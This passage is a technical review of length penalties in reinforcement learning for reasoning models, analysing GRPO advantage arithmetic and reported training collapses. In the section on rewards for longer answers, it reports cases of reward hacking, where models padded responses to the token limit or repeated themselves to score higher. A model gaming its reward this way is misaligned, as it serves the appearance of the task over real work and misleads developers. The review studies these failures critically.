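The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a tendency to stop early that it learns on problems it can never solve can spread to problems it would have solved with more reasoning. This would matter less if the model learned each problem separately, because shorter answers to the problems it can never solve would only save tokens.

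### When a group contains both right and wrong answers

In a group with both right and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards. If 70% of the answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.46. Dividing by it enlarges the length penalty and the correctness reward by the same factor, so a correct answer still offsets the penalty on 1/λ extra tokens. With λ = 0.00003, a difference of 2,000 tokens changes the advantage by about 0.13, while the difference between a right and a wrong answer changes it by about 2.2. In the group of four wrong answers, the same 2,000 tokens change the advantage by 0.89.

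Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, nevertheless trace the loss of accuracy under length penalties to mixed groups. Their example has six rollouts, three of them correct:

| Length in tokens | Correct? | Reward with the penalty | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | yes | 0.73 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| 2,500 | yes | 0.60 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| 4,000 | yes | 0.20 | +1.00 | −0.18 |
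| 2,800 | no | 0 | −1.00 | −0.85 |
| 3,800 | no | 0 | −1.00 | −0.85 |
| 3,200 | no | 0 | −1.00 | −0.85 |

With the penalty, the mean reward is 0.255, and the longest correct answer falls below it. Li and colleagues say that this answer's advantage drops from 1 to −0.17. The 1 matches a standard deviation calculated with the group size G as the divisor, while the −0.17 matches one calculated with G − 1. Using G for both gives 1 and −0.18, as in the table, and using G − 1 for both gives 0.91 and −0.17. The advantage with the penalty is negative either way, so the update discourages a correct answer.

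The penalty in this example is unusually strong. The rewards match α = 1 in a formula by Arora and Zanette, which subtracts up to α from the reward of a correct answer, depending on its length compared with the other correct answers. Li and colleagues report training results only for α up to 0.4. With α = 0.4, the advantage of the long correct answer would be +0.69.

Li and colleagues also work through a group of ten rollouts with α = 0.4, using an estimator that does not divide by the standard deviation. Only one of the eight correct answers, at 6,400 tokens, gets a negative advantage. Its advantage is −0.02, compared with −0.72 for the wrong answers. Another published reward compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far. On the same ten rollouts, at the strongest setting they tested, it gives six of the eight correct answers a negative advantage.

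For the reward c − λL, a correct answer has a negative advantage when

λ(L − L̄) > share of wrong answers in the group

With λ = 0.00003 per token and half of the 16 answers wrong, a correct answer would have to be about 16,700 tokens longer than the group's average for its advantage to become negative. If only one of the 16 answers is wrong, about 2,100 tokens are enough. With a penalty of this form, correct answers therefore get negative advantages mostly on problems that the model already solves.

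### Whether the negative sign is a mistake

Subtracting the mean does not by itself send training in the wrong direction. To raise the average reward, the algorithm changes the parameters in the direction of an estimated gradient. This gradient is the average of each answer's reward times the direction that makes that answer more probable. If every reward drops by the same amount, the expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together.

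The group mean includes the rollout's own reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting this mean is equivalent to subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts and multiplying the result by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group. This factor is the same for every problem, so it changes only the size of the step.

The negative sign therefore partly reflects the objective. If the model could adjust the probability of each answer separately, the exact gradient would make every answer with a below-average reward less probable. This would include an answer that scores 0.20 when the average is 0.255, and it scores that low because the developers chose a penalty that removes four-fifths of its reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem affects RLOO, a method that subtracts the average reward of the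 other rollouts.

The objection is still partly right, because a correct answer in a small group can fall below the mean if the other rollouts happen to be short and correct. The model also can't adjust its answers separately, so discouraging a long solution to one problem may discourage the checking and backtracking that another problem needs. But in the six-rollout example, the update as a whole favours correctness, since the advantages of the three correct answers add up to +2.54.

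Within one problem, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its direction. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that, as the group size G grows, GRPO's update approaches the ordinary gradient divided by a positive number, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G. That number differs between problems, so when the algorithm adds up the updates from many problems, those whose answers receive nearly equal rewards get far more weight than the average reward would give them. The combined update can then point in another direction, so calculating the best behaviour under c − λL cannot predict the result.

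### Diluted baselines and problems of unequal difficulty

Peng and colleagues name two further problems, both for the correct-only penalty. Let μ again be the share of correct answers in the group, and L̄_c their average length. Before any division, the advantage of a correct answer is

(1 − μ) − λ(L − μL̄_c)

They argue that the formula should compare L with L̄_c, the average length of the correct answers, but instead compares L with μL̄_c, which is smaller. They call this the "dilution of length baseline". If a quarter of the answers are correct (μ = 0.25) and those average 4,000 tokens, the formula treats a correct answer of 4,000 tokens as 3,000 tokens too long.

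Rearranging the formula makes this look less serious:

(1 − μ)(1 − λL̄_c) − λ(L − L̄_c)

The second term compares the answer with the other correct ones, as Peng and colleagues want. Dilution multiplies only the first term, the advantage of being correct, by 1 − λL̄_c. At λ = 0.00003, the advantage of the 4,000-token answer falls from 0.75 to 0.66. This slightly weakens the incentive to be correct, but the difference in advantage between two correct answers is still λ times their difference in length.

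Peng and colleagues' own accounts of dilution also conflict. In their analysis, dilution exaggerates the penalty. But they say it weakens the length signal when explaining an experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In that experiment, a model trained with the mixed baseline cut its answers from 4,662 tokens to only 3,973, compared with 3,248 for their full method.

A fixed coefficient is too harsh on hard problems, which need long reasoning, and too lenient on easy ones. This "difficulty-penalty mismatch" is mainly a property of the objective, and it is why the model in the earlier example stopped working on the hard problem. GRPO changes the balance further because, as *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) explains, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A given difference in length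 counts about twice as much when 1 of 16 answers is correct as when 8 are.

That paper found little effect on accuracy. After 80 training steps, a small model reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division or the averaging over tokens, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. But the experiment did not test groups in which only a length penalty makes the rewards differ.

### Different rewards, identical advantages

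*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division can remove information about how far apart the rewards are. It considers two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one reward is for a correct answer and the other for staying within a length limit, each rollout gets a total of 0, 1 or 2. Whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. (They would be −1 and +1 if the standard deviation were calculated with G instead of G − 1.) When compared with a rollout that is neither correct nor short, a rollout that is both therefore gets the same advantage as one that is only short.

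*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts, standardising keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If both are correct, even a tiny difference in length penalty therefore produces the same advantages as a difference in correctness would. In larger groups, standardising preserves the relative sizes of the differences but still discards their absolute size.

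Leaving out the division restores some of the lost information. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1. Liu and colleagues calculate that with more rollouts or more rewards, this change adds only a few distinct sets of advantages. In one of their training tests, leaving out the division stopped the model from learning the required format at all.

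Adding the correctness and length rewards with equal weight can erase the difference between correct and wrong answers before GRPO standardises the totals. In a group of three, two answers could be correct but too long and the third wrong but short. Each totals 1, so all three advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group. Under c − λL with λ = 0.00003, this tie would happen only if the correct answers were about 33,000 tokens longer than the wrong one.

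### Whether advantages grow without limit

Lee and colleagues offer a more dramatic explanation for collapse. In Proposition 1, they consider two wrong rollouts under a length penalty. They state that each advantage has a size of 1, but then claim that the advantages grow towards infinity as the two lengths converge, because the standard deviation approaches zero. They argue that such groups would cause "explosive gradient spikes" that pull the model towards zero length.

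The second claim contradicts the first. In the proof, the size of the advantage is the difference between the two lengths divided by twice their standard deviation. For two rollouts, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the size of the advantage is always 1. In the proof, however, the standard deviation shrinks while the difference stays fixed, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as exact for groups of two and leave larger groups as an open problem.

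Larger groups have a limit too. In a group of G answers, the advantages add up to 0 and their squares add up to G. If one advantage is A, the other G − 1 must add up to −A, so their squares must add up to at least A²/(G − 1). Then A² + A²/(G − 1) cannot exceed G, so |A| cannot exceed √(G − 1). In a group of 16 the limit is 3.87, which is the advantage of the quick wrong guess among 15 unfinished answers. Adding ε to the standard deviation can only shrink the advantages, so the limit still holds.

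The advantages do not shrink when the answers are close in length. Four wrong answers of 4,997, 4,999, 5,001 and 5,003 tokens get the same advantages as the four of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. A difference of six tokens is mostly chance, yet the update gives it the same weight as a difference of 6,000. Such updates shorten the answers very little, because the lengths they favour are almost the same as the ones they discourage, but they still change the parameters for reasons unrelated to correctness.

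GRPO uses only the rewards of the sampled answers, not the slope of the reward. If half of the wrong answers in a group exceed a fixed length threshold and half do not, those above it get an advantage of −1 and those below it get +1. Lee and colleagues also argue that a penalty with a fixed threshold is safe because its slope is zero almost everywhere. A better reason is that the pressure to shorten answers ends once every answer is below the threshold, since the rewards are then equal.

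The rest of their argument is that the penalty steadily pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers. This doesn't require infinite advantages, but it does require the penalty to be larger for longer wrong answers, as the proof assumes. For three of their configurations, however, the printed reward for a wrong answer is −β(1 − L/L_max), where L_max is the token limit and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is −β for an answer of no length and 0 for one at the limit, so longer wrong answers score higher. The formula may be a misprint. If the runs used it as printed, their all-wrong groups pushed the model towards longer answers, and the proposed mechanism can't explain why those runs collapsed.

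## Training runs in which answers got shorter and accuracy did not improve

Several teams have trained models with a length penalty and reported both accuracy and length. In the milder cases, answers got shorter while accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly, as the reward c − λL allows. In the worst cases, answers shrank to a few words and the model could no longer solve any problems.

### A run with this exact reward

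Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems. One run, GRPO+LP, used the reward described earlier, which subtracts 0.3 times the fraction of the token limit that an answer uses. The limit was 8,192 tokens, so λ was about 0.000037. Another run had the same settings but no length penalty.

They tested the models on four sets of competition problems. The hardest is AIME 2025, an American exam for strong school students. Each cell gives accuracy and the mean number of tokens per answer:

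| Test (number of problems) | Before training | GRPO+LP, step 400 | GRPO+LP, step 1,200 | No length penalty, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 88.8% / 5,553 | 86.8% / 3,279 | 68.0% / 561 | 88.8% / 4,091 |
| MATH-Hard (1,324) | 76.4% / 7,958 | 77.8% / 5,186 | 40.2% / 965 | 77.6% / 6,277 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 55.3% / 9,579 | 54.2% / 7,150 | 32.5% / 1,222 | 56.2% / 7,982 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 30.0% / 13,298 | 30.0% / 11,643 | 0.0% / 1,810 | 33.3% / 11,836 |

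At step 400, answers to MATH-500 were 41% shorter and accuracy was two percentage points lower, a difference of ten problems that could be due to chance. Accuracy on the other tests changed by less than 1.5 points. Peng and colleagues' penalised run had a similar result. Average reward had risen without accuracy improving, so this was over-optimisation for developers who wanted better answers, although those who only wanted shorter ones could have stopped at step 400.

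By step 1,200, the model's answers to MATH-500 were 90% shorter and it solved 104 fewer of the 500 problems. It had lost about a quarter of its correct answers on MATH-500, nearly half on MATH-Hard, and all nine on AIME 2025. The losses were larger on harder problems, as we would expect from the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem. But the average reward on MATH-500 had also dropped below its starting value, so the incentives in c − λL cannot by themselves explain the second half of the run.

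The run without a length penalty kept its accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the collapse. Its answers to MATH-500 also became 26% shorter, so some of the reduction in length at step 400 might have happened without the penalty.

### Penalties on correct and on wrong answers

Lee and colleagues suspected the part of the penalty that falls on wrong answers. To test this, they gave correct answers up to 0.3 extra for brevity and varied β, the strength of a separate length term for wrong answers. They trained one run at each of three positive values of β. At β = 0, which amounts to a correct-only penalty, they trained two runs that differed only in their random seed. The results on MATH-500 were:

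| Step | β = 0, first seed | β = 0, second seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

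All three runs with a positive β collapsed, even at β = 0.01, where the length penalty on wrong answers is one-thirtieth as strong as the penalty on correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers, however small, makes training highly prone to collapse. One of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed. They infer that penalising length only in correct answers is necessary for stability but not sufficient, and propose an adaptive version of this penalty, ACOER.

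The sweep cannot support the conclusion about wrong answers, because the formula printed for these three runs penalises short wrong answers and not long ones. Under that formula, a larger β should slow the shortening. Consistent with this, answers at steps 400 and 600 were longest at β = 0.10 and shortest at β = 0.01. This ordering doesn't settle which formula the runs used, because the two β = 0 runs had identical rewards and still differed by 1,900 tokens at step 400.

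Two more collapsed runs raise the same doubt. They used rewards from earlier papers, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut, and ended at 55.8% and 65.6% on MATH-500. As printed, GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length. ReCut gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, so a longer wrong answer scores higher. Of the seven collapsed runs whose formulas appear in the paper, only GRPO+LP penalises long wrong answers. All seven favour short correct answers, and the β = 0 run that collapsed had no other length term. Favouring short correct answers may therefore be enough to cause a collapse.

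Lee and colleagues' count of collapses is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They report that all eight methods with a length signal on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six others. That makes 14 methods, but they describe 11 configurations. They identify the one other collapse as the β = 0 run. This leaves out GRPO-LEAD, which also belongs among the others according to its printed formula, because the formula applies length only to correct answers.

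The surviving β = 0 run also lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues class it as stable because it kept 84.4% on MATH-500, but it solved three AIME 2025 problems instead of nine, and its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, almost as low as GRPO+LP. Developers who tested only on MATH-500 would have missed most of this loss.

All these results come from one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They did only one run for most settings and used one answer per problem in the tests. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and that they trained too few runs to estimate how often a correct-only penalty leads to collapse.

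### A length limit as a second reward

Liu and colleagues also trained models on correctness and length together, but used a fixed limit instead of a per-token penalty. A response received 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Shortening a response that was already within the limit did not increase its reward. They trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with groups of 16 and a cap of 8,000 tokens.

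In the run with the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward dropped. With GRPO, the correctness reward began to decline again after about 400 steps. The longest responses in each batch also grew sharply from then on, even though the average length reward stayed close to its maximum.

The final results with GRPO depend on the test:

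| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% → 23.1% | 91.5% → 10.8% | 51.7% → 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% → 50.2% | 85.6% → 2.1% | 68.0% → 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% → 54.6% | 71.3% → 2.5% | 71.8% → 70.6% |

Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by five to nine points, while on the other four tests no model lost more than one point and most gained. The average over all five tests hardly changed, so it doesn't reflect the loss on AIME, the hardest of them. The models had also exceeded 4,000 tokens most often on AIME, so the limit forced the largest change there.

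Liu and colleagues designed an alternative algorithm, GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them. The three models trained with it lost less accuracy on AIME 2024, but still finished 0.4 to 6.8 points below where they started. The comparison lacks a run without the length reward. Such a run might have raised accuracy over the same 500 steps, in which case the length reward reduced accuracy by more than the table shows.

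Liu and colleagues then tried to protect accuracy by giving the length reward less weight. With the 7B model and GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

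A simpler explanation follows from the reward itself. If the length reward has weight w, a response that goes over 4,000 tokens loses w, so going over raises the expected reward only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At a weight of 0.5, the extra reasoning would have to add more than 50 percentage points, which must be rare. At 0.25, it would have to add more than 25 points, which is plausible on some AIME problems. So the weight matters only once it is about as small as the accuracy that longer reasoning can add.

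### Kimi k1.5's length reward, applied from the start

Kimi k1.5 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Its developers used a length reward that compares each rollout with the shortest and the longest in its group:

s = 0.5 − (L − L_shortest) / (L_longest − L_shortest)

A correct rollout receives a length reward, s, which falls from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong rollout receives s only when s is negative, and otherwise 0. If all the rollouts have the same length, they all receive a length reward of 0. The developers multiplied the length reward by a weight, α, and added it to the ordinary reward.

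Because the penalty is scaled to the range of lengths in the group, the incentive to shorten answers doesn't weaken as they get shorter. If all the rollouts are correct and range from 90 to 100 tokens, the shortest scores as far above the longest as it would if they ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. The penalty per token is α divided by the difference in length between the longest and shortest rollouts, so it grows as the lengths converge.

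Kimi k1.5's developers added this length reward only in a later phase, because they found that using it too early harmed training. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested that finding in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*. They took an existing project that trains Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles and added the length reward from the first step, trying α at 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. They report that accuracy suffered and responses quickly became very short.

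They also ran the reward at α = 1 in three mathematics projects, and compared it with a correct-only penalty. The correct-only penalty was the formula by Arora and Zanette with its coefficient at 0.1, which removes at most a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. The table gives average accuracy and the mean response length at the last step:

| Project | Ordinary reward | With Kimi's length reward | With the correct-only penalty |
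|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL (puzzles) | 79% / 2,632 | 9% / 33 | 30% / 502 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 47.2% / 3,072 | 0% / 9 | 35.5% / 1,537 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | 43.0% / 840 | 0% / 8 | 29.5% / 242 |
| SimpleRL-Reason (mathematics) | 42.2% / 791 | 0.1% / 9 | 11.7% / 12 |

Nine tokens leave no room for reasoning and hardly any for the required answer format, so the checker probably found no answer in many of the responses that produced the near-zero scores.

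These runs collapsed rather than over-optimising the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, then at α = 1 a correct rollout scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0. Apart from any reward for formatting, a model that gets everything wrong therefore averages at most 0, while a model that solves nearly half of its problems would normally average well above 0.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a loss of exploration. At α = 0.1, they measured a gradual decline in the variety of wording and sentence structure in the responses. The way wrong answers were rewarded probably contributed. Early in training, many groups contain no correct rollout. The length reward then favours the shorter wrong ones, and GRPO's standardisation enlarges the difference. Once the responses are too short to solve anything, there are no correct rollouts to push the length back up.

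The reproduction supports the warning against early use, but it does not show that Kimi k1.5's own schedule failed. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), a later version of the paper, says that naively penalising length can destabilise training. Its method delays the penalty until training accuracy is improving steadily.

The correct-only penalty did less damage than Kimi's reward but still lowered accuracy in all four projects. Yuan and colleagues point out that the original experiments with this penalty lasted only about 100 steps. Such a short experiment can easily miss this kind of failure, since GRPO+LP still looked harmless at step 400. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) also reports training collapse with a fixed length penalty and proposes adjusting the penalty's coefficient during training.

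### The most accurate length lies in between

If longer answers were always more accurate, every length penalty would cost accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested this by training three small models many times with penalties of different strengths. For all three they used a reward called ALP:

R = c − λLa

Here a is the share of the model's rollouts on that problem that are correct, with a minimum of 1/16. An easy problem gets nearly the full penalty, and a problem the model never solves gets a sixteenth of it. They also tested two other methods of controlling length on one of the models.

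In most combinations of model and test, accuracy rose with average answer length up to an intermediate length, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 19.5% with answers of over 12,000 tokens when there was no penalty, and 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens at the best penalty setting. A moderate penalty thus came with shorter and more accurate answers, while the strongest penalties shortened answers below the length at which accuracy peaked, and accuracy fell.

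On AIME 2025, by contrast, accuracy rose with average length without peaking, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. The penalty that helped Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 exam therefore seems to have lowered its accuracy on the 2025 exam. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems are harder, so even the models' longest answers may have been shorter than the best length. Each exam has only 30 problems. Sampling 64 answers to each removes much of the random variation in the answers but none of the variation from the choice of problems.

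Experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ruled out two simple explanations for the peak. Strongly penalised models still did worse when every run had the same computing time, which gave those models more training steps, so the cause was not that shorter answers give a model less text to learn from at each step. Doubling the test's 32,000-token limit also left the pattern in place, so the limit did not explain why the longest answers failed.

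The best length also depends on how developers use the model. Nohara and colleagues found that the most common answer among the samples for each problem kept getting more accurate with length, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning also made more of the samples differ from that answer. A penalty that improves single answers would therefore reduce accuracy for developers who sample many answers and take a vote.

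Every point in these comparisons is a separate model trained for a fixed number of steps, between 180 and 480 depending on the model and task. The study therefore shows the effect of a stronger penalty but provides little evidence about the effect of longer training. Its results are still evidence against the idea that any length penalty on wrong answers soon makes a model collapse. ALP penalises long wrong answers, and the researchers standardised rewards within groups, yet these models remained useful. They might have collapsed later, but the two studies used different batch sizes, so their step counts are not comparable.

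One ALP run, with λ at 0.0001, failed. In that run, the sampling software and the training software briefly assigned very different probabilities to the same tokens. A second run with the same settings finished normally. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues also saw response length and test accuracy fall together, and they fixed this by changing the batch sizes. Length and accuracy can therefore fall together because of the training set-up alone.

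### Rewards for longer answers

Some developers have rewarded length instead of penalising it, because models that reason better often write more. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) gave each response 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, then added its length as a fraction of the maximum. A wrong response scores at most 0 and a correct one at least 1, so every correct response outscores every wrong one. The responses became longer, but accuracy suffered.

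Chen and colleagues read the samples and found that as responses grew longer, fewer finished before the limit. The reward encourages this. If an unfinished response counts as wrong, it scores −1 for correctness and +1 for length, a total of 0. A response that finishes at half the maximum length and is correct with probability p scores 2p − 0.5 on average. When p is below 25%, the model scores higher by writing until it reaches the limit. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, and conclude that longer responses result from better reasoning and do not cause it.

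They also tried a bonus for words that often accompany careful reasoning, such as "wait" and "verify", and capped it at 20 uses. This too made the responses longer, but without the clear loss of accuracy.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a "cosine reward" that scores a short correct answer higher than a long correct one and penalises a long wrong answer less than a short wrong one. They wanted the model to keep thinking when it was unlikely to have the right answer. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model they had first trained on long worked solutions.

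With a plain reward for correctness, the reasoning grew past the limit of 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy at times fell to nearly zero. The cosine reward made both length and accuracy steadier. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, and did not learn to solve them. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of trying another approach, became less frequent. A penalty for repeated phrases shortened the reasoning and improved test results. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues made the reward for correct answers increase with length, and the length grew explosively.

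Yuan and colleagues included the cosine reward in their comparison and got the opposite result. In all four projects, responses shrank to between one and seven tokens, and accuracy was zero. The cosine reward gives very short wrong answers nearly its lowest score, so training failed to maximise it. The starting models may explain part of the difference, since Yeo's model had already learned to write long solutions, while the puzzle run began from a base model that had not.

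## Training runs in which accuracy held, and what else changed

Several teams have used a length penalty to shorten a model's answers with little or no loss of accuracy. But training can also shorten answers without a penalty, and a model can change in other ways even when its score on mathematics problems stays steady.

### Shorter answers at nearly the same accuracy

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, designed the correct-only penalty that Yuan and colleagues later tried in four other projects. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

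1 − α · sigmoid(z), where z = (L − mean length) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct answers to the same problem. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length scores 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.71. Since α is always below 1, every correct answer outscores every wrong one.

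If the model halves the length of every answer, the mean and standard deviation of the lengths halve too, so each score under this reward stays the same. The average reward is therefore roughly the accuracy times (1 − α/2), however short the answers become, whereas the average of c − λL rises as answers shorten at the same accuracy. Training still shortens the answers, because at each step the shorter correct ones score higher than the longer ones.

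Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 3,200 mathematics problems. Training lasted 100 steps, each with 32 problems and eight rollouts per problem. They compared each reward with the average of the other rollouts and did not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy and mean tokens per answer for the 7B model. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems.

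| Setting | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% / 1,626 | 93.3% / 4,044 | 55.7% / 13,173 |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 93.6% / 1,346 | 92.7% / 3,340 | 53.7% / 11,725 |
| α = 0.05 | 92.7% / 943 | 92.3% / 3,259 | 56.0% / 10,768 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7% / 812 | 92.1% / 2,824 | 51.3% / 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9% / 249 | 88.3% / 1,978 | 53.3% / 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3% / 106 | 83.3% / 1,719 | 51.3% / 9,832 |

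At α = 0.1, answers to MATH-500 were 30% shorter and accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower, a trade many developers would accept. At α = 0.4, accuracy was about ten points lower on both MATH-500 and GSM8K. Arora and Zanette suggest that the answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt, but the answers may simply have become too short. The AIME scores come from only 30 problems and do not fall steadily as α rises, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

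The strongest penalty did more damage on the easier tests, the reverse of the earlier example with an easy and a hard problem. This is because the formula compares the length of a correct answer with the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem. An extra thousand tokens adds only a small penalty on a hard problem, where lengths vary by thousands, but a large one on an easy problem. There is no penalty on a problem that the model never solves.

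The length penalty also worked better than a stricter token limit. When Arora and Zanette cut off the original 7B model at 8,000 tokens, it scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with an average of 3,321 tokens. The model trained at α = 0.1 was more accurate and used fewer tokens. Training the model to imitate its own shortest correct answers worked far worse, reducing its accuracy on AIME 2024 to 20%.

Arora and Zanette also prove that the penalty leaves accuracy at 100% for a perfect optimiser. The proof assumes that the model can learn any probabilities over a fixed list of responses, and that the list contains a correct response to every prompt. It therefore does not account for a real model's need for intermediate steps. Their own results at α = 0.4 show that the guarantee does not hold in real training.

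*ShorterBetter* (Yi, 2025) reports larger reductions on models of the same two sizes from the same family, with outputs 50% to 80% shorter and accuracy maintained.

### Shortening without a penalty

Training shortened answers even without a length penalty (α = 0). On MATH-500, the 7B model's answers shrank by 17%, more than half of the 30% reduction at α = 0.1. The 1.5B model's answers shrank by 35%, from 5,310 tokens to 3,469, and its accuracy rose slightly.

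Comparing a penalised model only with its starting point can also hide accuracy lost to the penalty. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 76.3% before training and 79.5% after training at α = 0.2, but it reached 85.8% when trained without a penalty, 6.3 points higher. The run without a penalty also nearly doubled the length of the answers on this test, so training alone does not always shorten them.

Lee and colleagues saw the same effect in their run with no length penalty, in which answers became 26% shorter with no loss of accuracy. They reported this run at step 1,000 because that was its best checkpoint, but reported the stable penalised runs at step 1,200. This makes the run without a penalty look slightly better by comparison.

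Arora and Zanette offer two guesses about why answers shorten anyway. Their starting models had learned by imitating a larger model and had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so their answers may have had obvious waste to remove. The training problems may also have been too easy.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) point out that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. For the same 7B model on MATH-500, correct answers averaged 3,204 tokens and wrong ones 10,436. Training that makes correct answers more common could therefore reduce the average length. But these averages mix easy and hard problems, and hard problems produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so the averages don't show that a shorter answer to a given problem is more likely to be right.

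Fatemi and colleagues also derive how the training algorithm itself affects answer length. In PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, the average loss per token is roughly proportional to −R/T under common settings, where T is the length of the answer and R is its reward minus the reward the model predicted. A shorter answer therefore has a lower loss when R is positive, and a longer one does when R is negative. They recommend a second phase of training on problems the model sometimes solves, which should shorten its answers.

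Their experimental evidence for this is weaker than they claim. They trained a model on four problems it could never solve, found that the loss fell as the answers grew longer, and called this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But a fixed negative reward averaged over more tokens gives a smaller loss, whatever made the answers longer.

Training on correctness alone can also remove text that the developers wanted. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content breaks a policy. When the models were rewarded only for the right label, their explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were almost empty. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, largely because shorter explanations made fewer claims to check. Since the label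 has only two possible values, the models probably gained little from explaining their choice.

The Meta team then added a reward for explanations whose length fell within a target range. On one task, this raised one model's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, from 0.47 to 0.54. A second model stayed at 0.49. The uncertainty ranges for the first model overlap widely, so the benefit to accuracy is unclear. The shrinkage is clear, and it occurred without a length penalty.

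### One penalty for every problem, or a budget for each

*The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) compares a single length penalty for all problems with a separate length budget for each problem. A single penalty seems crude, since hard problems need longer answers. The paper is mainly about another method, which trains a model to reproduce an internal signal that makes it stop reasoning. Jayabahu and Adeleke ran the comparison first, to see whether reinforcement learning could shorten the reasoning.

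Each budget started at the median length of the model's correct answers to that problem. During training, it moved towards the earliest point at which the model already gave the right answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC, a set of American competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean reasoning tokens | Change in tokens |
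|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 6,280 | – |
| Plain length penalty | 80.3% | 5,911 | −5.9% |
| Best per-problem budget | 83.0% | 5,996 | −4.5% |
| Per-problem budget, full training data | 79.2% | 6,264 | −0.3% |

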